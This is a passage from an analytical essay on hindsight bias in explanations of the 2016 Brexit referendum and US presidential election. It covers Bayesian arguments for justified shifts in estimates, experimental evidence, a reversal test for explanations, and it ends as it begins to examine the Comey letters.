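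Two trained annotators applied the codebook to 50 English-language articles on subjects such as Covid-19, migration and the war in Ukraine. A third person settled their disagreements, leaving 11 articles with hindsight bias, in 19 passages averaging 13 words. The annotators agreed better on whether an article contained hindsight bias than on any of the other eight features, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed least on where it appeared. If each had marked 100 words as hindsight, only about 33 would have been the same words. Readers can apparently sense that an article treats its outcome as obvious without agreeing on which sentence does so, perhaps because the impression builds up from what the article omits.

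Software did no better. Fettach and De Bie gave six large language models the same articles, with a one-line definition of each feature instead of the full codebook. Even with ten worked examples, the models found hindsight bias in 7.5 articles on average, when the true number was 11. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, found it in fewer than two. For features with an obvious verbal cue, such as negative vocabulary or a quoted expert, the models flagged far too many passages. They had less guidance than the annotators, and newer models may do better. Still, a search for tell-tale phrases would probably miss much of the hindsight in articles about 2016.

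A sentence can sound like hindsight bias and still be accurate. "It was always clear that Reagan would win" sounds like hindsight, but the polls of 1984 support it. The same sentence about Trump is false, though its wording doesn't show that. A reader who finds such a phrase can check it against forecasts made before the vote.

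## How far a result should change the estimate of how likely it was

Forecasts made before a vote show what people expected, but not whether they were right to expect it. One result cannot settle that, but it is some evidence about the chances. Someone who sees a die land on six ten times in a row should suspect that it is loaded, and an analyst who gave Leave a 25 per cent chance should raise that estimate somewhat after Leave won. Part of a hindsight shift can therefore be justified. It is harder to say how large that part is, and what the raised figure is an estimate of.

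### What evidence there was, and what it supported

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that it is often perfectly rational to raise one's estimate of how likely an event was after learning that it happened. He gives two independent reasons for this, and he uses "hindsight bias" for any such rise, including the justified ones.

One reason a result should change the estimate is that people who judge an event afterwards rarely have all the evidence that existed before it. Suppose a juror must decide how probable a derailment was on a bad stretch of railway. The juror has expert testimony and official reports, but not a long-serving employee's years of first-hand observations. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the derailment suggests that some of what the employee saw pointed to danger. Even without seeing the employee's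 evidence, the juror should raise the estimate of how strongly it supported a derailment.

The law professor Chris Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, had already put numbers on a similar argument. An experimenter fills one urn with 75 red balls and 25 black ones and another with 25 red and 75 black, then picks one by tossing a coin. A first group watches the experimenter draw a ball from it. If the ball is red, the group should think it 75 per cent likely that this is the mostly red urn, and if it is black, 25 per cent. A second group waits outside and does not learn the ball's colour. The experimenter puts the ball back, calls the second group in and draws a red ball in front of everyone. The second group should now be 75 per cent sure that this is the mostly red urn, so it should put the chance that the first ball was red at 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5 per cent. Its average estimate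 of how likely the first group thought the mostly red urn was, before the second draw, rises from 50 to about 56 per cent.

This works only if somebody was in a position to know. Sanchirico adds that this person must now be unable or unwilling to tell everything, since otherwise one could ask them. A manufacturer who tested a product before it hurt someone meets both conditions, but earthquakes fail the first because nobody predicts them well. Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, think an Italian court probably overlooked this when it claimed that a group of scientists and a former official should have known more than they did.

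The American election was more like the earthquake than the faulty product. The campaigns had the best private evidence, and the result shocked even Trump's own pollsters, so his win is only weak evidence that there was hidden information pointing to it. State pollsters could have noticed that their samples included too many graduates, but no data collected before the final week could include the choices of people who made up their minds during it.

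Hedden's other reason applies even to someone who has all the evidence, because people can be unsure what their evidence supports. Suppose a researcher has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but only half remembers the formula for one step of the analysis. One version of the formula puts the chance of cancer after exposure at 0.999 and the other at 0.001. The researcher considers them equally likely to be right, and so is 50 per cent confident that a particular exposed person will fall ill. If the person does, the researcher should become much more confident in the 0.999 version and conclude that the data had probably supported a high figure all along.

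Forecasters in November 2016 could all read the same public polls, but they disagreed about how to allow for errors that pollsters share. Wang's method gave Trump about a 1 per cent chance of winning, and the most cautious published forecast gave him 29 per cent. His win was evidence about which method to trust, and therefore about what chance the polls had justified giving him before the vote.

Hedden also has a more formal argument. Most philosophers who write on the subject accept that people should become more confident in a claim when they learn that their evidence supports it more strongly than they had thought. If learning A makes B more probable, then learning B makes A more probable, because both mean that A and B occur together more often than they would by chance. So learning that the claim is true should make people more confident that their evidence strongly supported it.

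Hedden uses a case from the philosopher David Christensen to argue that even a perfect reasoner can have grounds to doubt what the evidence supports. A flawless reasoner proves a theorem and then learns that her coffee contained a drug that makes 99 per cent of people commit logical slips without noticing. Her proof is sound, but she should no longer be certain of it. The case is a reply to the objection that a perfect reasoner would never have such doubts, so that this second reason excuses only people who are already reasoning badly. Hedden does not claim that it settles the matter, but the objection matters little for elections, because people who read polls are not perfect reasoners.

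Hedden defends only some shifts in people's estimates. People can shift their estimates further than the evidence warrants, or shift them to protect their self-esteem. Hedden's defence is of little use to an analyst without a way to tell when a shift is too large.

### The size of a justified shift

In *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* (2024), the philosopher Kevin Dorst states the conditions in a form that allows a calculation. In the first example, a stranger has to guess how confident Dorst's brother is that Dorst likes broccoli, and might say 60 per cent. If the stranger then learns that Dorst does like it, they should raise the guess to 80 or 90 per cent, because the brother probably knew.

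Dorst then argues that people are in much the same position with their own opinions. They know that they are exactly 50 per cent confident that a fair coin will land heads, but someone who says 75 per cent about a political question might really be a little more or less confident than that. If they think they tend to be more confident of things that turn out to be true, then learning that something was true should raise their estimate of how confident they had been of it.

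Let X be the earlier probability that a person is unsure about. It can be the chance that somebody really gave an event, or the chance that the evidence really supported. Let T be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, let p be the person's overall probability that it will happen, and let E stand for an average weighted by probability. The covariance of X and T, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is E(X × T) − E(X) × p. The size of the shift then takes two lines:

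E(X, given the event) = E(X × T) ÷ p, because T is 0 wherever the event fails to happen.

E(X, given the event) − E(X) = [E(X × T) − E(X) × p] ÷ p = Cov(X, T) ÷ p.

So the justified shift equals the covariance between the earlier probability and the truth, divided by the probability of the event. The shift is positive exactly when the covariance is, as Dorst proves. It is zero for someone who is certain what the earlier probability was, or who thinks it had nothing to do with the truth. For a given covariance, the shift is larger when the event looked less likely. Fischhoff's students also shifted their estimates more for endings that had looked unlikely, though that alone does not show that they shifted them by the right amount.

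### The forecasts of 2016

Suppose an analyst on the eve of the American election considered three readings of the evidence, which gave Trump a 1, 15 or 29 per cent chance of winning. The lowest and highest are roughly the extremes of the published forecasts. If the analyst thought each reading equally likely to be correct, the average chance was 15 per cent.

After the win, each reading's weight is proportional to the chance it gave of a win. The three chances add up to 45, so the weights become 1/45, 15/45 and 29/45, or about 2, 33 and 64 per cent. The new average is (1 × 1 + 15 × 15 + 29 × 29) ÷ 45, or 23.7 per cent. The formula gives the same answer. If the analyst takes each forecast at face value, the covariance is the variance of the forecasts, which is (14² + 0² + 14²) ÷ 3, or 130.7. Dividing by the original average of 15 gives a shift of 8.7 points, from 15 to 23.7 per cent.

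The analyst should therefore now think that Trump had about one chance in four, which is still less than the most cautious forecaster had said in advance. Other starting weights give other answers:

| Weights on the 1, 15 and 29 per cent forecasts before the vote | Trump's chance, estimated before (per cent) | Trump's chance, estimated after (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15.0 | 23.7 |
| 10, 30 and 60 | 22.0 | 26.0 |
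| 60, 30 and 10 | 8.0 | 19.0 |
| 90, 5 and 5 | 3.1 | 17.5 |

People who trusted the 1 per cent forecast should change their estimate the most. But no weighting of the forecasts can raise the estimate above 29 per cent, because that is the highest forecast in the average.

The estimate after the win can reach 90 per cent only if the analyst took seriously, before the vote, a reading that gave Trump more than a 90 per cent chance. Suppose a fourth reading gave him a 99 per cent chance, and the other three shared the remaining weight equally. The estimate then reaches 90 per cent only if the fourth reading had a weight of about 53 per cent beforehand. An analyst with those weights would have given Trump a 59 per cent chance on the eve of the election, about twice the highest published forecast.

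The estimate can also rise sharply if the analyst thought beforehand that the polls, properly read, made the result almost certain, but did not know which result. Suppose the analyst gives a weight of one in seven to Trump having a 99 per cent chance and six in seven to his having a 1 per cent chance. The estimate is then 15 per cent before the vote and 93 per cent after he wins. Hedden's cancer researcher reasons like this and moves from 50 per cent to 99.8. The arithmetic is sound, but it needs a reason to think that the evidence was decisive, and the evidence in 2016 was of a close race. Someone could still insist that everything was settled in advance, but that is a claim about determinism, not polls.

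The formula also works backwards, as a check on anyone who reports a large change of mind. The bank analyst wrote 25 per cent for Leave on 22 June and later said that a sensible person would have written 45. For the result to justify a rise of 20 points from 25, the analyst's uncertainty in June must have had a variance of 20 × 25, or 500, which is a standard deviation of about 22 points. The analyst must therefore have thought that the evidence might as easily support 3 per cent as 47. If the June note presents the 25 as a careful reading of the polls, most of the rise came from something other than the result.

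All this uses only who won. The size of the win is also evidence, and a narrow win gives weaker support to a claim of near certainty. NCP's forecast had Leave on 47 per cent of the vote, with a typical error of four points, and gave it a 25 per cent chance of winning. A rival forecast with the same typical error would have needed to predict about 55 per cent for Leave to give it a 90 per cent chance. A reader who knows only that Leave won should favour the rival by 90 to 25, or 3.6 to 1. But Leave won 51.9 per cent, about five points above NCP's forecast and three below the rival's. If errors follow a bell curve, that result favours the rival by only about 1.5 to 1.

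Dorst published another defence of commentators after the American election of 2024, *No, post-election punditry isn't hindsight bias*. For 2016, at least, the calculation can justify a commentator's move from 15 per cent to 24, but not from 15 per cent to "Trump had to win".

### What the experiments ask people to do

If some shift is justified, psychologists may have been counting good reasoning as bias for fifty years. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, argues that they have not. Gerken restates Hedden's points as two principles and argues that psychologists often recognise them, use them in their explanations and take account of them when designing studies and interpreting data. Gerken concludes that there is ample evidence of a real bias and that Hedden is wrong to accuse the field of a fallacy.

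The record partly supports Gerken. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey wrote that someone who does not know a decision-maker's probabilities may assume they were higher for an outcome that occurred. They tried to remove this effect by giving participants the same statistics the doctor in the story had. Sanchirico, who quotes them, doubts that this was enough, because participants could still imagine that the doctor knew more about the patient.

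Legal writers were less careful. Sanchirico counted about 120 articles that mentioned hindsight bias in connection with juries, but a search of the writing that applied the bias to law found only two references to the rational use of outcomes, both in footnotes. The articles often relied on experiments like one by Kamin and Rachlinski, in which a city decides whether to pay someone to watch a drawbridge for debris in winter. Fewer than a quarter of the people who judged the decision in advance put the risk of a flood above ten per cent, the level at which the city ought to pay. Of those who learned that a flood had happened, well over half held the city responsible. But because the city had built and run the bridge, people could reasonably infer from the flood that the city knew more than the case file mentioned. How the law should treat such inferences is still unsettled. Wittlin (2016),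 in *Hindsight Evidence*, thinks that courts would more readily accept the value of outcomes as evidence if they had a better theory of how it works.

So whether Hedden and Dorst can explain an experiment depends on the question its participants had to answer. If the question is how likely the event was, their arguments apply in full. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* tried to show that the shift in the estimate is a mistake even then. Participants read about a farmer who spends her flood-protection budget on the kitchens of her workers' lodgings. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a storm floods the lodgings and kills three people. Those who read about the flood rated it as more likely beforehand than the other group did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also thought the farmer had worse reasons to expect a dry year.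 Nobody in the story saw the storm coming, which leaves little room for the idea that she had private warning signs.

Kneer and Skoczeń then showed 84 other people both versions side by side, with two farmers who differed only in their luck. About four in five gave the two floods the same probability, to within five points. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that people do not, on reflection, think that an outcome affects its own earlier probability, and that the shift in the first experiment was therefore an error. Hedden agrees that an outcome does not affect its earlier probability, but he holds that it is evidence about that probability. Two identical farms must have had the same chance of flooding, and someone who sees one farm flood and the other stay dry should use both outcomes to estimate that chance. His view therefore also predicts equal ratings.

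When an expert witness in another experiment stated that the chance of a flood had been 5 per cent, the difference between the two versions shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Dorst's formula predicts this as well, because people who are sure of the earlier probability have no reason to revise it. More than half the participants still put the chance above 5 per cent, so not everyone fully accepted the expert's figure.

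In other experiments, people estimate what they would have said if they had not known the outcome. Defenders of hindsight disagree about this case. Sanchirico thinks it is rational to use the outcome when guessing what somebody else believed, but irrational when working out what one would have thought oneself. Dorst's argument covers both cases, because people can also be unsure of their own opinions. Fischhoff's students overshot by about nine points on both questions. They were given four possible endings, so their average starting figure was 25 per cent. By the formula, a rise of nine points from 25 is justified only if their typical doubt about what an uninformed reader would say was about 15 points, which is believable. They would also need to be confident that uninformed readers' answers track the truth, and there is little reason for that when the subject is a page on a forgotten war.

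The defence is weakest in memory experiments. Someone who wrote down 15 per cent and must now recall the figure should say 15, whatever has happened since. Dorst replied to critics that the shift follows from probability theory for anyone who updates on new information and whose opinions tend to track the truth. Critics could avoid this conclusion only by assuming that people always know exactly what their earlier opinion was, which Dorst considers unrealistic. This is a fair reply about opinions, which can be vague, but it does not apply to a number someone wrote down. Dorst accepts that the shift is irrational in people who are certain of their earlier judgement.

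A forecaster who has forgotten the number can use the outcome to guess at it, but good guesses would not lean towards the result on average. Suppose someone makes 300 accurate forecasts, a hundred each of 1, 15 and 29 per cent, and 45 of the events happen. For each of the 45, the forecaster's best guess at the forgotten number is 23.7 per cent, by the same sum as before. The forecasts actually given for those events also average 23.7 per cent, so the guesses that are too high and those that are too low cancel out. The students who recalled their forecasts of Nixon's trips, however, did lean towards what they thought had happened. That could be rational guesswork only if they greatly overrated their skill as forecasters.

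Hindsight bias apparently comes from learning something about the subject, not merely from seeing a number. Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021), in *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, gave 292 people a task about the populations of countries. Participants showed hindsight bias when the numbers they saw gave them information about populations. A group that saw the same numbers but believed they were film budgets did not show it.

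### Two figures

After a vote, an analyst needs two figures. The first is the probability the analyst gave beforehand, copied from the document, which the result cannot change. The second is the probability the analyst now thinks the evidence had supported. To calculate it, the analyst lists the forecasts people made at the time, gives each a weight, multiplies each weight by the chance that forecast gave to the actual result, and rescales the weights to add up to 100 per cent. The average of the forecasts under the new weights is the revised estimate, and the rival forecasts do not justify a larger change in hindsight. A complete and honest report would be, for example, "I said 15 per cent, and I now think 24 would have been better."

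The weakness here is that the analyst chooses the weights after the result is known. An analyst who remembers always doubting the pollsters will put a heavy weight on whichever forecast came closest. It is safer to start with equal weights, or with weights justified by earlier elections, and to show how the answer changes with others. In practice, earlier elections don't help much, because presidential elections come only once every four years and one result may not separate the forecasts clearly. Trump's win favoured the 29 per cent forecast over the 15 per cent one by only about two to one. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue that, without strong evidence of how well forecasts perform, the public attention they get is difficult to justify.

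Evidence about which forecasters are better can accumulate only if they leave their old forecasts unchanged. If someone who had published a 15 per cent chance of a Trump win had changed it to 24 after the election, that forecast would have looked almost as good as the other forecaster's 29, and readers in 2020 would have had less reason to prefer one forecaster to the other.

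## Deciding what exactly has to be explained

Once analysts know what people expected of a vote, and how far the result should change that expectation, they have to decide what they are trying to explain. Someone who asks "Why did Brexit happen?" may want to know why Leave got 52 per cent and not 49, why it came anywhere near half, why hostility to the EU had grown over the years, why pollsters expected a different result, or why the British government held a referendum at all. A good answer to one of these questions can be a poor answer to another, and some of the disputes about 2016 are between people answering different questions.

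### Working backwards from the result

Gelman and Azari, in *19 Things We Learned from the 2016 Election*, separate the surprises of the American campaign, working backwards from the result. Explaining why the polls in the decisive states were wrong means studying the people who answered surveys, while explaining why Trump won those states means studying voters. Before election day, he had been running at about 48 per cent of the two-party vote, though many observers would have expected closer to 40 for a candidate so unpopular and without his whole party behind him. Before that, he had beaten a crowded field for the Republican nomination.

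Party loyalty explains the 48 per cent well. Fewer and fewer Americans vote for the other party's candidate, and most Republicans who disliked Trump in the spring voted for him in November because the alternative was Clinton. But loyalty cannot explain the nomination, because his rivals were Republicans too. Gelman and Azari point instead to a failure of coordination. Many leading Republicans opposed Trump but did not stop him, and in a race with many candidates and no party labels to guide voters, one of the most disliked contenders could win.

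Britain had a referendum because Cameron promised one in a 2013 speech, saying it would settle the European question in British politics (Spisak, 2026, *The European question, ten years on*). Cummings thinks that Cameron never had to make the offer, and that he gave way to media pressure after mismanaging his party and misreading swing voters. Raines (2016), in *The inside story of how Britain ended up with Brexit*, a review of two early books on the campaign, also asks whether Cameron needed to call the vote. That question is about one politician and his party, and answering it cannot explain why 17.4 million people voted Leave.

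Hostility to the EU grew over a much longer period than any campaign. Cummings researched opinion on Europe between 1999 and 2002, while working against joining the euro, and again in 2014 and 2015. In the first period, people in his focus groups were already unhappy about immigration but did not think the EU had caused it. By 2015 they largely blamed the EU. The financial crisis had also destroyed much of their trust in politicians and banks, and months of news from Greece had made the EU look like a failure. He estimates that speeches, articles and campaigns about the EU over those fifteen years had almost no effect.

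The American pollsters' inquiry separated two of these questions most firmly. Kennedy and colleagues reported only on how the polls performed, and referred readers who wanted to know why Trump had won to other sources. They allowed that the reasons for his win and for the polling errors might overlap. Voters who chose Trump in the last week are part of both explanations, since they helped him win and most polls were too early to catch them. The failure to correct for having too many graduates in a sample helps explain only the polling errors. If every pollster had made that correction, fewer people would have been surprised, but Trump would still have won unless better polls had led the Clinton campaign to act differently.

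A factor can also matter little for one question and a lot for another. State rules put Trump's name above Clinton's on every ballot in Michigan, Wisconsin and Florida, and a presidential candidate gains about a third of a percentage point from being listed first. Kennedy and colleagues call this a minor reason, at best, for polling errors of several points. But Trump won Michigan by only about 0.2 points, so the order of names might have decided that state. It would not have decided the presidency, because Clinton also needed Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

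### The best case for Marr's account

In October 2016, Andrew Marr gave a single explanation for the referendum result: furious left-behind voters had turned on the political elites. He traced their contempt for elites to the financial crisis of 2008, and wrote that any referendum in such circumstances comes down to one question, "Are you happy with the way things are?", to which the answer was no.

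Marr did not apply this to everything. A week after the vote, in *The biggest blunder of them all*, Marr (2016) attributed the referendum itself to a "catastrophic error of judgement", which is a political accident and has little to do with left-behind towns. Read alongside that article, the October passage answers a narrower question, and it works best as an explanation of why the vote was close.

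Only a large cause can explain why the referendum was so close. Remain had the government, the main party leaders, most big employers and the status quo on its side, and it began well ahead in the polls. The side that wants change usually needs a big early lead because it loses support as the vote approaches. Cummings describes Vote Leave as having a few dozen effective people, and an organisation that size could not have produced 17 million votes from nothing. He agrees with Marr this far, writing that campaigns "can ride big waves but they almost never make them". He names the financial crisis, immigration and the troubles of the euro as the three forces that made the contest competitive.

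A long-term cause is also easier to check against records from before the vote. Goodwin and Milazzo (2015), in *Britain, the European Union and the Referendum*, published six months before the vote, described a long British tradition of Euroscepticism and reported that British voters had consistently thought less well of EU membership than voters on the continent had. Hindsight cannot explain those findings. They support a structural cause, but only partly Marr's, because the tradition began well before the 2008 crash. Contempt for politicians also predates the crash. In 2004 Cummings helped run the campaign against an elected assembly for north-east England. Despite having almost no money and facing opposition from the regional establishment, the campaign won by nearly four to one with the slogan "politicians talk, we pay".

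The best evidence for a large cause may be that similar things happened elsewhere. David Lidington, a minister under Cameron who campaigned for Remain, gives an account close to Marr's in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum* (Lidington, 2026). He writes that global competition and new technology had squeezed living standards, and that the 2008 crash convinced many people the system was rigged against them. When he told voters on their doorsteps what the European market did for growth and jobs, Leave supporters replied that they saw none of it in their own lives. He thinks the same forces brought voters to nationalist parties across Europe and to Trump's Republicans. If he is right, the explanation cannot lie wholly in Boris Johnson's decision to back Leave, or in anything else that happened only in Britain.

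Lidington has a motive too, because blaming a force that no campaign could have resisted excuses the campaign that lost. Cummings makes this complaint about Peter Mandelson, a Remain supporter who said that 48 per cent looked like a miracle given the populist tide. But Lidington's claim is modest. He also lists immigration, and he is explaining why millions of people were discontented, which would have needed explaining even if Remain had won. The comparison with other countries is also limited, because many of them shared the discontent but only Britain held a vote on leaving the EU. Explaining that difference requires going back to Cameron's promise.

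LSE (2016) published a reply on one of its blogs in the same month, arguing that accounts like Marr's let educated, liberal people off too lightly by treating Brexit as something a different Britain had done to them. This objection does not make the accounts false. The reply also pointed out that many mainstream politicians joined the Leave campaign in 2016, whereas in Britain's first European referendum, in 1975, the opponents of membership had looked like an odd alliance of extremists. Respectable leaders may have turned discontent into votes, and Marr's account leaves them out.

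### Whether Leave should have won by more

Cummings's main objection to Marr is that if Marr were right, Leave would have won by much more. He writes that millions of people were unhappy with the way things were and would have liked to be out of the EU, but reluctantly voted to stay because they feared the consequences.

Independent figures from before the vote support him. What UK Thinks' *How deeply does Britain's Euroscepticism run?* reports that 65 per cent of people in the 2015 British Social Attitudes survey were sceptical about the EU, with 22 per cent wanting to leave and 43 per cent wanting the EU to have less power. The survey had recorded a higher total only once since 1992. But when it asked directly about membership, 60 per cent wanted to stay and 30 per cent to withdraw. The Herald reported that 40 per cent thought leaving would damage the economy and only 24 per cent thought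 it would help. What UK Thinks' *Brits are deeply Eurosceptic, but may still vote to remain* concluded that most people were unlikely to vote Leave unless they also came to believe it would make Britain better off.

If every sceptic had voted Leave, Leave would have won by 65 to 35. If only those who favoured withdrawal in 2015 had done so, it would have lost by about two to one. The actual result was between the two, so discontent alone did not determine it. The timing is also a problem for Marr. Discontent with the EU was already near its peak in 2015, when two-thirds of those with an opinion wanted to stay. A survey is a poor guide to a vote a year away, but a cause that had been present for years cannot by itself explain why so many people changed their minds in the last few months.

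Cummings's own figures support the same conclusion. By the summer of 2015, he writes, about a third of the electorate wanted to be in the EU, another third strongly wanted to leave, and a fifth would have liked to leave but worried about jobs and living standards. Suppose that only these three groups voted, and all at the same rate. If the worried fifth had considered only whether they were happy with things as they were, they would all have voted Leave, which would have won about 61 per cent. If they had split evenly, the result would have been a tie. Leave needed a little under six in ten of them to reach its actual 51.9 per cent. Cummings also believed that the committed Leavers were keener to vote, in which case Leave needed fewer of the worried fifth. These are one campaign's estimates and the sum is rough, but it shows that the worried fifth could have decided the result either way.

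Marr could fairly reply that he never said every discontented person voted Leave. Anger can push voters towards Leave while fear pushes some of them back towards Remain. This account is more believable, and Cummings's objection does not apply to it, but it no longer explains who won, because the result then depends on how strong the fear was. Marr also never said how many people were unhappy, so his account fits a narrow win, a big win and a narrow defeat equally well.

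### The reversal test

An account that fits every result from 45 to 65 per cent explains too much, a fault Gelman and Azari warn against. Their example is a remark by their colleague Thomas Basbøll, who wrote after Trump's win that social science and democracy are incompatible. They are willing to consider the claim, but point out that he could have made it just as well a few days before the election. They see no reason to tie such a judgement to one particular result.

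Their warning can serve as a test of any explanation. *If one or two voters in a hundred had chosen the other side, would people have told the same story, and would it have been just as true?* In 2016, 19 in every thousand voters switching sides would have reversed the referendum, and about three in every thousand switching in the three northern states would have reversed the election.

Cummings is confident that if Remain had won, commentators would have said that the economy was always going to beat a revolt against elites. Most of them had said so before the vote, he writes, and some had already drafted the columns. One journalist wrote that a Remain win ought to make Cameron "the genius strategist of western democratic politics". Cummings replies that 600,000 votes either way do not make one group geniuses and the other morons, and he applies this to his own side. People have praised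 him for cleverly holding back immigration until late in the campaign, but he says he had been trying for weeks to get prominent supporters to talk about it and the timing was mostly luck.

The American counterpart is the complaint that Clinton should have campaigned in Wisconsin, where she made no stops that autumn and Trump made five. The political scientist Seth Masket notes in *Learning from Loss* that every public poll of the state in the final two weeks had her ahead, so moving resources there from closer states would have looked like a serious mistake. Her campaign spent heavily in Pennsylvania and lost it by about the same narrow margin. Masket attributes the complaint to people's tendency to presume that whatever the winner did was right and to suspect every choice the loser made. If she had narrowly won Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Michigan, the same schedule would have looked efficient.

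The more useful half of the test is whether the story would have been just as true if Leave had lost, because this shows what the story explains. Marr's description of angry, left-behind voters would have been just as accurate if Leave had won 49 per cent. But he also claims that the referendum really asked whether people were happy with the way things were, and on that reading a 49 per cent vote for Leave would have meant that they were, although hardly anyone's feelings would have been different. So his description of voters can stand as an explanation of why the vote was close, but the claim that "the answer was no" should go.

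Failing this half of the test is not always a fault. Any true explanation of who won would be false if someone else had won. For example, "Trump won because late deciders in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania went for him" would be false if he had lost. The mistake is to treat who won as evidence of what a whole country is like.

Gelman and Azari discuss the film-maker Michael Moore, who published an article more than a month before the election predicting a Trump win and naming the Rust Belt (the old industrial states of the north), angry white men and turnout. He got a lot of credit for it. If Clinton had won comfortably, the credit might have gone instead to pundits with special insight into white suburban mothers. Or people might still have talked about angry white men, since 48 per cent would have been far more than most had expected of Trump when the campaign began. Gelman and Azari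 therefore separate predictions of the winner, which are hard to get right in a close race, from insights into how a group of voters thinks, which can be sound whoever wins. They also prefer to treat explanations of a close election as additive, with each factor adding some votes or taking some away. An analyst can then accept that Moore was right about one group without treating that group as the whole explanation.

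### Two portraits of one country

Commentators often describe a whole nation based on who won an election. Masket compares what they wrote about Americans after 2008 and after 2016. When Barack Obama won, *The New York Times* described him as sweeping away the last racial barrier in American politics, and a cartoonist suggested that the country had finally ratified the principle that all men are created equal. Eight years later, commentators described a society full of racial resentment that was making little progress towards equality, where frightened rural whites and scornful coastal elites did not understand one another. Masket writes that the country had changed little in between. Obama won nearly 54 per cent of the two-party vote in 2008, and Clinton won 51 per cent in 2016.

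The reversal test works better on the second portrait than on the first. Obama won by about seven points, and he would still have won if two voters in a hundred had switched. Some of what people wrote in 2008 was also true because he won, since a Black man had become president. The mistake was to infer from that what the electorate believed, when 46 per cent of voters had chosen his opponent. In 2016 the same kind of claim rested on the votes of fewer than 40,000 people.

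In *The 2016 Presidential Election*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina quotes writers who saw Trump's win as a victory for hatred of women or a reminder of the power of racism. He then imagines that Clinton had paid more attention to the Rust Belt and that 39,000 votes had gone the other way. The next day's story, he thinks, would probably have been "Americans reject racism and sexism!" He finds that voting in 2016 was little different from 2012, and says that under proportional representation, where seats follow vote shares, commentators would have called it a status quo election. In a winner-take-all system, small shifts in votes can bring large changes in government, so analysts cannot infer how much voters changed from how much the government changed. A large shift in votes can also bring little change in government. Ronald Reagan's share of the vote rose by eight points between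 1980 and 1984, while the large Democratic majority in the House of Representatives shrank by only sixteen seats.

Fiorina also has evidence that does not depend on who won. Only about a third of voters thought Trump had the right temperament for the presidency, but 46 per cent voted for him. During the campaign, only about 40 per cent of his supporters said they were voting more for him than against Clinton. Many votes for Trump were therefore not endorsements of what he said. In his own explanation, Fiorina separates two kinds of cause. Long-term dissatisfaction gave Trump an opening, and most forecasts based on the fundamentals pointed to a nearly even race. The candidates then made the small difference that decided it. He thinks other writers have paid too little attention to Clinton's weaknesses, and that Joe Biden would probably have won.

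Some studies find that 2016 differed from 2012. Sides, Tesler and Vavreck (2017), in *The 2016 U.S. Election*, find that attitudes to immigration and to African Americans mattered more to people's choices in 2016 than they had four years earlier, because Trump concentrated on those subjects. The two parties' supporters had also become more divided by race and education during Obama's presidency. Gelman and Azari report that Trump did better than the previous Republican candidate in poorer counties and worse in richer ones, and that the usual gap between rich and poor voters shrank.

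Both findings can be right, because totals can stay nearly the same while many voters switch parties. If three voters in a hundred move from the Democrats to the Republicans and two move the other way, the Republican share rises by only one point, although five voters have changed sides. Fiorina is right that the total gives no sign of a great change in American values, but the greater weight of attitudes to race and immigration would have been just as real if Clinton had won. Explanations of what motivated voters should therefore rest on comparisons between voters rather than on who won.

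### A lesson from the tenth anniversary

The same habit persisted ten years after the referendum. On 23 June 2026 the political scientist Ece Özlem Atikcan, who studies referendum campaigns, wrote that the standout lesson was that economic arguments alone rarely win high-stakes political contests. She argues that the Leave campaign gave the risk a moral meaning, as a chance to take back control, and that voters accepted an uncertain economic future in exchange. Experts had expected warnings about the cost of leaving to persuade them.

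If Remain had narrowly won, a campaign built mainly on economic warnings would have beaten one built on control and identity, and somebody could have written, with about as much support, that economic fear usually wins. The warnings did have some force, since the 2015 survey found far more people sceptical of the EU than willing to leave it, and worry about the economy was a likely reason. Cummings, who had reason to mock Remain's strategy, thinks Cameron was right to concentrate on the economy. He also rejects the contrast between economics and identity, because for millions of voters Vote Leave's promise to spend the EU membership bill on the health service was an argument about living standards.

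Atikcan's word "rarely" refers to more than one vote, and her research on other campaigns may support it. The British result adds little support, because it nearly went the other way. Her claim that many people will accept an economic risk for something they value more is better supported, since a Leave vote of 49 per cent would have been almost as good evidence for it.

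## Working out how much one factor could have changed

Claims about a single election or referendum, such as "austerity caused Brexit" or "the FBI made Clinton lose", are easier to check than general lessons like Atikcan's. We can compare the net number of votes the factor gained for the winner with the number the winner could have lost and still won.

### Effects and margins

Let m be the winner's margin and d the factor's net effect on that margin, both in percentage points. Without the factor, and with everything else the same, the margin would have been m − d. The factor was a but-for cause of the win only if d is larger than m, since the other side would then have won without it. The effect has to be net because most campaign events also put some voters off. A rally that wins 30,000 votes and loses 25,000 has gained 5,000.

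A supporter who turns out instead of staying at home moves the margin by one vote, while a voter who changes sides moves it by two. A factor that only brought extra Leave supporters to the polls therefore had to bring out about 1.27 million of them to decide the referendum, twice as many voters as it would have had to win over from Remain.

Trump won Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. If a factor added 0.8 points to his lead in all three states, he would have lost the presidency without it. Removing that effect is equivalent to about four in every thousand voters in those states switching from Trump to Clinton. The minimum needed to change the result is slightly lower, at three in every thousand, because a uniform shift gives Clinton more votes than she needed in Michigan.

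The margin largely determines how many but-for causes a result has. Suppose that ten factors each added two points to the winner's lead in 2008, when Obama won by seven points, and that ten others did the same for Trump in 2016. All ten would have been but-for causes in 2016, but none would have been in 2008. People looking back would find ten decisive mistakes by the losing side in 2016 and none in 2008, although each factor shifted the margin by the same amount.

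Estimates of d also have errors. If the best estimate of a factor's effect is one point, with a typical error of one point either way, the chance that the true effect was above 0.8 is only about 58 per cent. An analyst with that estimate can say that the factor may well have decided the election, but not that it did.

### The last fortnight of the American campaign

On 28 October 2016 James Comey, the director of the FBI, announced in a letter that the bureau would review new evidence in its investigation of Clinton's emails. On 6 November, two days before the election, he announced in a second letter that the emails called for no new action. Clinton's campaign said the first letter had cost her the presidency. Kennedy and colleagues tested this claim in two ways.

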